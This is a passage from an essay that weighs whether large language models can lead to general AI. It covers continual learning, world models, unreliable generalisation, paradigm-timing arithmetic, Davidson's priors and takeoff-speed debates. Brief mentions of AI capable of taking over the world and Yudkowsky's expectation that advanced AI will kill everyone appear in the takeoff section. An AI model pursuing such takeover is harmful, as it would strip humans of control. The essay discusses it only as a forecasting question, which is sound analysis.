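Patel's underlying point is stronger, though people who build these systems disagree about it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with him, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence pointed the other way. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied from his own experience that once he has figured out how to make an AI do something, the job is done for good. But this is an example of Mowshowitz learning, rather than the AI.

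Researchers are also trying to let models learn after training. The Mint column describes work from June 2025 in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had LLMs write their own training notes and update their weights with them. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set went on to solve over 70% of them. It is less certain that a large model could absorb a year of office work this way, because a network that trains on new material tends to lose old skills that depend on the same weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that it is "totally curable". He has an interest in saying this, as he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. He does not champion LLMs, which he reckons amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

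The problem seems to have still been open in late 2026. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript, unconfirmed by DeepSeek, in which the Chinese company's founder calls continual learning central to its research. Astra's two scores do show that better memory within a task can make up for some of what is missing, but only over the hours of a game, not the years of a job.

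### Learning from little data

LLMs are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to talk without reading any. If intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skill, as Chollet proposes, then using so much text to acquire their skills is a reason to consider LLMs less intelligent.

LLMs need far more data to learn than a child does. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors deny that this counts against the models' intelligence, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays no worse than one who needed a single year (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Elisa Freschi, in a comment below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks that this misses the point. She argues that when the gap is so large, the simplest explanation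 is that a baby recognises patterns while an LLM relies on the sheer volume of its data.

The chess reply works for skills that a model already has, but not for tasks with little data to learn from, such as treating a disease with forty known patients or following the habits of one small firm. General AI would have to manage many tasks like these. For such tasks, the relevant measure is how much data a model needs to learn each one after its enormous first round of training, which developers pay for only once however many copies they run.

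ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the ARC games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the Provider Adapter harness at its maximum setting, Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would still be more efficient than AI after models could finish the games. The result shows that an LLM can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but Astra may still score lower than the players on Chollet's full definition, because it started with vastly more reading than any of them.

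### World models

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next and what would happen if it acted differently. By watching and handling objects, an infant learns that cups hold water and that unsupported things fall. Writers seldom state such facts, so a system that learns from text picks them up only in fragments. Quanta Magazine reports that LeCun wants an entirely new, non-generative architecture, roughly one that predicts the important features of what comes next without producing every word or pixel. According to the same article, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself if the training data include enough video and simulated 3D scenes.

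There is some evidence that language models form internal models of the world. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, then found that they could read the board position from its internal activity. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* warns against generalising too much from this result, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board position, while no description in words can completely determine the state of a real place such as a kitchen.

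Part of the dispute is about what a world model has to do. Chen and colleagues require only that it can answer questions about what would happen under different circumstances. By that standard any good LLM has one, since it can describe what would happen if somebody turned over a glass of water. *Critiques of World Models (2025)* sets a more demanding standard, that a world model should simulate possible futures in order to choose between actions, in social and emotional matters as well as physical ones. An agent could answer the question about the glass and still be very bad at simulating futures for this purpose.

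The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a related complaint in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He says that the General Problem Solver, a program from 1957, could easily outperform OpenAI's o3 at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The older program started from an explicit model of the puzzle, but its programmers had supplied that model, so by Chollet's reasoning they deserve the credit for it.

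Astra had to build its own world model. ARC Prize found that Astra described unfamiliar games in compact notes, using an algebraic shorthand that it devised as it went along. The notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. With a further harness that let it run code, Astra wrote software for individual games. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and later a model of the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is a world model by either definition, although the world is small and follows fixed rules. LeCun can still say that LLMs have no adequate model of the physical world, but that matters less if general AI need not do physical work.

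### Unreliable generalisation

Marcus's older and broader criticism is that neural networks perform well on cases close to their training data but unpredictably on others. Training finds whatever regularities reduce the error on the examples. Some of these regularities don't hold beyond those examples, and the developers often can't tell which ones until the model fails.

As a result, LLMs' abilities are very uneven. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and with finishing the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet in one ARC-AGI-3 game, neither Sol nor any other leading model got past the first level in the official harness. When OpenAI let Sol retain its reasoning, it completed all six levels. Some apparent failures to generalise are therefore faults in the test setup. But people can identify these faults only after a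 model fails, and a business that relies on an LLM has to know beforehand whether it will work.

LLMs also hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues respond that humans have false memories and cognitive biases, yet nobody denies them general intelligence for that reason. A commenter on Daily Nous rightly replies, and I think most employers would agree, that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas an LLM's errors are much harder to predict.

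An employer can work around errors it can predict, but a model's errors do not automatically become more predictable as it gets better at hard problems. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, then the newest leading model, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in several ways. This is the impression of one heavy user, who continued to use a different company's model for most things.

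### New ideas

One view is that LLMs must fail at truly new problems, because a model that learns to produce likely text should be good at recombining what people have already written and bad at anything else. On this view, reinforcement learning helps only so far, because training can't reward an idea that the model never produces.

Recent results in mathematics, if even a modest share of them stands, show that LLMs can do more than repeat their training data. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. In late November, he reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer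 can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A newsletter is a second-hand source for such a large claim, and mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. It is also unclear how much Alpoge contributed.

Mathematics suits LLMs unusually well, because a program can check a proof. Most research has no such check, and Kirgis and colleagues tested how LLMs do without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on graphics processors and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then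 graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed hypotheses that resembled the authors' own first ideas, but gave up on them too early, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no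 signal could work.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included. The study attributes the weakness of the models it covers to poor judgement about which ideas deserve more work. That counts against the hope that LLMs will soon work out what they still lack without people to direct them.

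Developers might be able to train this judgement through reinforcement learning, using the AI reviewers' verdicts as the reward, since those reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

### Has general AI already arrived?

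Chen and colleagues think that LLMs are already general AI, so the search for a path to it is over. They define general intelligence as enough breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real strength in each. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a test in March 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly every human from counting as generally intelligent.

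The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that behaviour is not enough to prove intelligence, since a large enough table of stored replies could in principle pass any typed test. We know that a human brain produced a person's good answer, and Maudlin thinks taking that into account is proper reasoning, not bias. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers build LLMs to produce the signals these tests look for, so using those signals as proof is circular. He would say that an LLM that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

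Both objections are stronger against the claim that LLMs think than against the claim that they can do what people do, and a forecast about general AI concerns the second claim. Salvaggio himself grants that a machine is functional for coding if its code runs. The better reply to Chen and colleagues is that there is little evidence that LLMs have some ordinary human abilities. A competent researcher changes course when an approach fails, and a competent employee is better at the job after a year. Both abilities demand far less than revolutionary discovery.

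In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of generality itself by arguing that humans are specialists too. Evolution made humans good at what their survival required, and they mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a cheap program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

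They may well be right, but it makes little difference to the forecast, because we can drop the word "general" and still ask when a machine will match people across the range of things they do. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace that goal with a harder one, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps where people are incapable. They suggest building it with world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. LeCun is therefore hard to cite in support of premise 2, because although he doubts that LLMs lead to human-level AI, he thinks he knows what might.

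## Does the lack of a known path mean a long wait?

If LLMs turn out not to be a path to general AI, someone will have to find another, and according to premise 3 this will take a long time. Critics of the premise mostly reply with stories about experts who dismissed an invention a few years before it appeared. Three of these stories come up often, and all three are more complicated than the usual versions.

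### Experts who saw no path

The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that hopes of getting power from the atom were moonshine. The remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he read about the speech in The Times the next day and that afternoon thought of a way to get that power. If an element gives off two neutrons (particles with no electric charge) whenever one neutron splits its nucleus, those two can split two more nuclei, which release four neutrons, and a large enough lump of the element will keep the reaction going. The first such chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech.

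Accounts differ on what Rutherford said. In one version he was speaking only of the means and knowledge of the day. In another he added that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The milder claim was correct. He was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, and the physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the efficiency of getting energy that way to making antimatter at CERN to run an engine. Protons carry a positive charge, so nuclei repel them and nearly all of them miss. Szilard's idea needed the neutron, an uncharged particle that physicists had discovered only the year before. If Rutherford did say "never", he made the same mistake as in premise 3, assuming that no method could work because the known ones didn't.

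Szilard did not have a complete path either. He knew of no element that behaved as he needed, and his first guess, beryllium, looked promising because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. Uranium worked, but nobody knew that its nucleus could split until the end of 1938. The American Nuclear Society's comment that his concept worked the first time anyone tried it leaves out the five years before that discovery. The length of the wait also depends on the goal. Rutherford's stronger remark was about commercial use, and nuclear power stations did not supply electricity to the public until the mid-1950s, more than twenty years later.

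Enrico Fermi, who built the 1942 reactor, had been doubtful himself. In early 1939, soon after the news about uranium, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him on Szilard's behalf about a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Fermi answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent. His later success doesn't show that this estimate was wrong, though people tell the story that way, because about one in ten of the things to which a careful person gives a 10% chance should happen. Fermi could also say what he was unsure of, which was whether uranium gives off spare neutrons when it splits, and experiments settled that within weeks. People who say that general AI has no known path can rarely name an experiment that would change their minds.

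The third story is about Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Wilbur told the story himself in a speech in Paris in 1908, and said he had avoided predictions ever since. His remark seems to have expressed his discouragement after a season of gliding in which the brothers' wings produced far less lift than published figures had led them to expect. That winter they built a small wind tunnel and took their own measurements. American Heritage dates the first practical powered aeroplane, which could circle and stay up for half an hour, to October 1905. So the best-informed person in the field predicted fifty years when powered flight was two years away, or four if the aeroplane had to be practical.

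### Breakthroughs that did not come

Believers in premise 3 can also cite examples. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not do so in 1985, or for a long time afterwards.

Simon thought he had a path to general AI. He and Allen Newell had written the General Problem Solver, a program that reached a goal by repeatedly reducing the difference between its current state and the goal, and they believed that human thinking worked in much the same way. He expected similar programs on faster computers to get the rest of the way. His case shows that a path people think they know can turn out not to lead to general AI.

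Fusion power has been slow to arrive even though informed people have been able to state the steps towards it for seventy years. Physicists have understood since the 1930s that stars release energy by fusing light nuclei, and they know that a reactor has to keep hydrogen hot and dense enough for long enough. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an experiment in California finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers had put into it, about 3.15 megajoules against 2.05, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion power station sells electricity yet.

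The study by Armstrong and Sotala that Brooks cited shows how common Simon's mistake has been. The predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years ahead, and predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those whose dates had not. Forecasts that put general AI about twenty years away, whether made in 1960 or 2010, are almost useless for estimating when it will arrive.

The people who made these forecasts were not necessarily foolish. Someone who rolls a die until a six comes up should expect to need six rolls at the start, six more after ten failures, and still six just before the winning roll. If the missing idea for general AI is about equally likely to turn up in any year, a sensible forecaster will predict the same wait every time and be badly wrong just before it is found.

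### What the stories leave out

Aviation shows that the lack of a known path does not always mean a long wait. Few sceptics would claim that it does. Sceptics generally mean that the wait will probably be long, and to test that we need to know how often such waits are short.

Anecdotes cannot show whether the lack of a known path means a long wait, because the ones people hear are not a representative sample. If the experts of some decade wanted a hundred inventions that they had no idea how to build, and five arrived within ten years, writers would keep quoting what the experts said about those five and rarely quote what they said about the other 95. A reader who knew only the famous quotations would conclude that experts are usually wrong when they see no path, even though 95 of the hundred inventions did not arrive within ten years. Collecting the failed promises of AI and fusion has the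 opposite effect, making long waits seem more common than they are.

A better test would start from a list of problems that someone drew up before knowing the answers. Mathematics comes close, because people can often state a conjecture exactly before anyone knows how to prove it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) cites an AI Impacts investigation of notable conjectures, which found that an unsolved one had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, or about 6% per decade. On this record, a long wait is normal, but a short one is not especially unusual. However, conjectures are a poor model for general AI, as Davidson admits, and the record predates the recent surge in proofs by LLMs.

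### How soon might a new paradigm come?

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to use a calculation instead of the stories. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become general AI, then asks how big a change would be needed. He thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. On his reading, LeCun objects only to the last large step, the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and LLMs still use. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. So the sceptics think general AI needs one more advance about as large as the transformer, or perhaps as large as deep learning.

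To estimate when such an advance might come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The reasoning behind it is short. The gap between the transformer and the next advance of that size has some unknown length, and with nothing else to go on, one can treat today as a random moment in it. There is then a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of the gap. If it does, the nine years since 2017 make up at least three quarters of the whole, and at most three years remain. In general, when the last advance was *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

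*t* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

This gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The same calculation for modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, gives a 25% chance within about five years. He concludes that even someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should take the late 2020s or early 2030s seriously.

The formula also implies a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81, though he gives these longer waits less attention. He calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait, arguing that the number of AI researchers is growing very fast and that AI will soon help them. These are reasons to expect a shorter wait than the law implies, but they don't set a maximum.

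Some of his readers objected to the law itself. One Astral Codex Ten commenter complained that an argument from a single data point is one step away from making things up. Another noticed that the predicted date moves later as time passes. If the next paradigm comes in eight years, someone who applies the law a year beforehand will expect to wait another sixteen. A defender compared the situation to a video game in which killing monsters sometimes yields a rare item. A player who doesn't know the odds and has killed many monsters without finding the item should conclude that it is rarer than it first seemed and expect a longer wait. The critic agreed that this works when we are completely ignorant, but replied that with AI we aren't, since we know the dates of several earlier advances and the gaps between them have been shrinking.

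I think the critic had the better of this exchange, but knowing the earlier dates makes the calculation harder to trust, because somebody has to decide which of them count. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to current LLMs. The law gives these results for four of them:

| Kind of advance needed | Last example | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like models that reason at length | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
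| Like the transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Like modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Like the multi-layer network | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Every row uses the same arithmetic, but the date by which general AI has an even chance of arriving ranges from 2028 to 2085. The forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of row, which is a judgement about how much LLMs lack. Someone who agrees with Larson that general AI needs a theory of abduction would reject every row, because Larson thinks the field has never made an advance of the right kind.

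Even an advance as large as the transformer might not be the one that general AI needs. Sceptics themselves say the transformer was a very large advance that did not lead to general AI. If only half of such advances would lead to it, the chance of getting the right one within three years is closer to an eighth than a quarter.

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that AI companies have no reason to gamble on new paradigms while scaling still works. If it stops working, he says, they will spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have, and progress will resume from where it left off. His account of their motives is plausible. One of his readers suggests that continual learning has had little attention for this reason, since a company that releases a new model every couple of months gains little from one that keeps learning after release. An idea that is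 missing through neglect may be quicker to find than one that people have looked for and failed to find. But Alexander's argument requires one of the existing proposals to work, and the sceptic claims that nobody has good reason to expect that of any of them. His own list includes a wait of 43 years between the multi-layer network and modern deep learning. The idea was available all that time, but computers were too slow for it. Computer speed is a much smaller obstacle now, and how fast a company could scale up a new design is a separate question.

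### One missing idea or several

Everything so far has assumed that a single advance would be enough. Suppose instead that general AI needs several, and that they arrive at random, on average once every nine years. The chance of at least one in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/9), where e is about 2.718. For five years this comes to 43%. The standard formula for random arrivals, the Poisson distribution, gives the chances when more are needed:

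| Advances still needed | Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 81% | 96% |
| 2 | 11% | 50% | 85% |
| 3 | 2% | 23% | 65% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 1% | 12% |

Going from one missing advance to three cuts the five-year chance by a factor of more than twenty, but the thirty-year chance by only a third. The rate of one advance in nine years is a guess from very little evidence, but the pattern would hold at a different rate.

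Nobody knows which row is right, so a fair estimate has to average over them. A sceptic might give a 50% chance that one advance is missing, 25% that three are, and 25% that six are. That implies about a 22% chance that general AI arrives within five years and a 67% chance that it arrives within thirty. Nearly all of the 22% comes from the case where only one advance is missing. Two people can therefore agree that LLMs are not enough and on how fast the field makes discoveries, but still disagree sharply about the next five years because one thinks a single advance is missing and the other thinks three are.

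The list of six unsolved problems from the Effective Altruism Forum doesn't necessarily favour the bottom row, because one advance may solve several problems. Someone in 2005 might have thought that speech recognition, translation and image recognition each needed its own breakthrough, but deep learning served for all three. Similarly, a way for models to learn on the job might also make them more reliable and need less data, or it might equally do neither.

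### An estimate from ignorance

Davidson's report is an earlier and much fuller attempt to work out what someone who knows nothing about the path should expect. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has since heard only how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and that they have not succeeded. Success means building programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Davidson asks how likely this person should think success is by the end of 2036.

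In a classic method from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, each year counts as an attempt at general AI with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and every possible value of that chance is assumed to be equally likely at the start. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson rejects this answer because of what it implies about 1956. Somebody who reasoned like this at the start would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Nobody should think that about an ambitious research project. His remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. If this is 1 in *N*, and the estimate responds to failure at the speed he prefers, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success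 within another *t* years works out at

*t* ÷ (*t* + *n* + *N* − 1)

This is Lindy's formula with *N* − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. Davidson's central value for *N* is 300, which gives a probability of 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%, by 2036. The probability is 9% if *N* is 100 and 1.5% if *N* is 1,000.

So the result depends mainly on *N*, which he takes from comparisons he calls fairly weak. Scientific fields have often achieved their central aims, taking a median of 75 years in his 11 examples, but those examples leave out the failures. Perhaps only two inventions in history have changed work and society as much as general AI might, which suggests a first-year chance below 1 in 130. The conjectures give 1 in 170. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

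Davidson then changes what counts as an attempt. If progress depends on research effort, each 1% increase in total AI research should count, and the estimate for 2036 rises to 8% because the field has grown quickly. If it depends on computation, each 1% increase in the largest amount used to train a system should count, and the estimate rises to about 15%. Averaging over these versions, with some weight on general AI being impossible, he arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he finds plausible give from 1% to 18% for 2036.

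He also tried models in which general AI needs several separate breakthroughs. The chance of general AI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, whereas the table above gives much lower figures when several are needed. This is because he set each model to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years, so needing more breakthroughs moved the chance from the early decades to the later ones. The models also don't specify how many of the breakthroughs have already happened, so only one may be left. A sceptic who wants a low number for the near future has to claim that several remain, which takes some knowledge of the path.

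Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) uses diagrams to explain the framework as a sequence of attempts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the framework useless, because there was never a clear-cut first attempt whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson replies that the attempts are a convenience. The framework depends on the spread of belief about how much total effort general AI will take, and one can have such beliefs without thinking that research is a series of yearly random trials. This seems right, but the commenter's main worry remains, since the belief about total effort is still mostly a guess.

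Years of failure lower the estimated chance only slightly. With *N* at 300, the 64 years up to 2020 reduced the chance of general AI in the following year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of general AI by 2036 below about 5% cannot be relying mainly on the field's record of failure. They must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

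Some of his inputs soon went out of date. He assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost either $100 million, which he considered conservative, or $100 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Faster spending means more attempts by 2036, which raises the estimate. But companies have already made many of those attempts, and they count as failures unless Chen and his co-authors are right that general AI is here. In the simplest version, which counts only calendar years, the estimate for 2036 has fallen from 4% to under 3% because only ten of the sixteen years are left.

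A larger change concerns evidence that Davidson deliberately left out. He warned in 2021 that his near-term figures were probably too high, because his method ignored how far the best systems of the day were from general AI. The isolated person in his method still doesn't know about LLMs. This omission is also why Davidson and Alexander differ so much. Davidson counts from 1956 and adds 300 years of hypothetical failure, while Alexander restarts the count in 2017 and assumes that one more step of the same size will be enough to reach general AI.

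Davidson's central estimate is an 80% chance that general AI will not arrive by 2100, which supports premise 3 better than any story about Simon or fusion. But the estimate is for someone who has heard nothing about AI systems since 1956, so a sceptic who relies on it in 2026 has to explain why it should guide people who use these systems every day.

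## Why expect general AI to be approached gradually?

Someone who accepts that general AI could arrive within ten years may still expect warning, because they think slightly weaker systems will come before each stronger one (premise 4). The arguments for this premise come partly from economics and partly from the history of other technologies.

### Gradual, slow and noticed

Progress is gradual if each level of ability follows a slightly lower one, slow if it takes a long time, and noticed if informed people recognise what is coming before it arrives. These are easy to confuse. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people often fail to distinguish a jump from fast but continuous progress.

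According to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the world's tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, and then the Egyptians built a pyramid 62.5 metres high. Progress was extremely slow but included a jump. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in New York in 1931, had a main span nearly twice as long as any before it. This jump can't have surprised many New Yorkers, who had watched its construction for four years.

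Gradual progress can also be very fast. In an online exchange with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano imagined AI that doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after three (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). If each doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months adds up to 12. AI would still pass through every intermediate level, but most levels would be too brief for anyone to react.

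The usual vocabulary makes the confusion worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts compares these definitions with Christiano's, under which a takeoff of several years, which Bostrom would call moderate, can count as slow. A slow takeoff can also start early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for general AI that arrives early and develops gradually.

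### A slightly worse machine first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave the version of the gradualist argument that most later writers respond to. The argument is that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to make than the machine itself, so somebody will probably make it earlier. For example, before an AI that can run a chemistry project alone, there should be one that can run it if a chemist corrects its mistakes once a week.

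Christiano expects an AI that is just short of incredibly intelligent to produce almost as much economic growth and military power. If he is right, people will pay for the weaker AI. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, since its owner would make enormous profits for six months. A long gap without such weaker AIs would mean that every investor had overlooked those profits.

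Developers will therefore build the weaker systems and customers will use them, so the world will have changed a great deal before the strongest systems exist. Christiano thinks the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI will probably last years, rather than months or decades.

The argument depends on competition, and Christiano accepts that jumps happen where there is little of it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was far better than earlier Go programs. He says this happened because individual programmers had driven progress in Go until a large laboratory took up the problem. He puts even that jump at only a few years of progress. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time general AI is close, which would leave few easy improvements for a newcomer to find. But he told Yudkowsky that he would move towards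 the opposing view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. His prediction would be wrong if growth rose from 3% to 100% without several years at rates in between.

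Christiano's "slow" takeoff is in one respect the more dramatic forecast. Suppose that output first doubles within a single year in 2040. On the gradual view, the economy of 2038 is already growing faster than any large economy ever has, whereas on the sudden view 2038 looks much like today. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano therefore says the dispute is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. Yudkowsky objects that this comparison assumes the same date for superintelligence on both views, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. He is right that the large effects might then be further away.

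The test is also too loose to establish premise 4. A laboratory could build general AI through a sudden breakthrough in 2030, companies could take four years to double world output with it, and output could double again the year after. Christiano's prediction would then come true even though general AI had arrived without warning. His argument about slightly worse machines concerns the period before general AI, but his test measures economic growth, much of which could come after it.

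Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, disputes the step about value. He argues that a system with 95% of a later system's ideas may have less than 10% of its effect. For example, nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano could answer that this is one of his exceptions, because hardly anyone was working on such currencies. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for Christiano. Yudkowsky says the first version was clearly a precursor of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. When users need a minimum standard, a small improvement in quality can greatly increase a system's value.

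Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Small innovations, many services and slow adoption

Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion earlier, for a different reason. When he debated Yudkowsky in 2008, he compared the coming of AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People developed gears, then steam engines, then railways, and each invention made others possible. The world changed completely over some decades, but industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment.

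Hanson thinks that a capable mind consists of many specific skills and pieces of knowledge, so a single innovation usually adds little. If general AI needed ten thousand improvements of similar size, a laboratory that secretly found ten of them would be ahead by only 0.1% of the total. LLMs fit this view poorly in one respect, because a single training method gave them translation, programming and much else. But they also learned from an enormous amount of text in which people had recorded their small discoveries, which fits his view better.

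The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that general ability has to come in a single machine. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job such as translating, designing parts, writing programs or developing new services. A hospital that wanted help with a rare disease would ask for a new service, and the development service would produce it. The collection would have general ability because it could acquire any skill people asked for, even though each part remained specialised.

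In Drexler's picture, general AI may not arrive on any particular day, because each new service extends the range of services only a little. However, the service that develops other services matters far more than the rest. As long as engineers have to check its work, the range can grow only as fast as they can check. If it became reliable enough to work without them, the range might grow very quickly, so the final stage could be short even though each service adds only a little.

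In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be gradual because adoption is slow. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it and from spreading those products through the economy. People and organisations take time to change how they work, and they are slower still where mistakes can kill. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit much from electricity. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and the larger gains came after they rearranged whole buildings around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that general AI is a milestone. They know of no level of ability at which the effects would suddenly arrive, and they think other businesses and governments would learn nothing about what to do next from a company's announcement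 that it had reached general AI.

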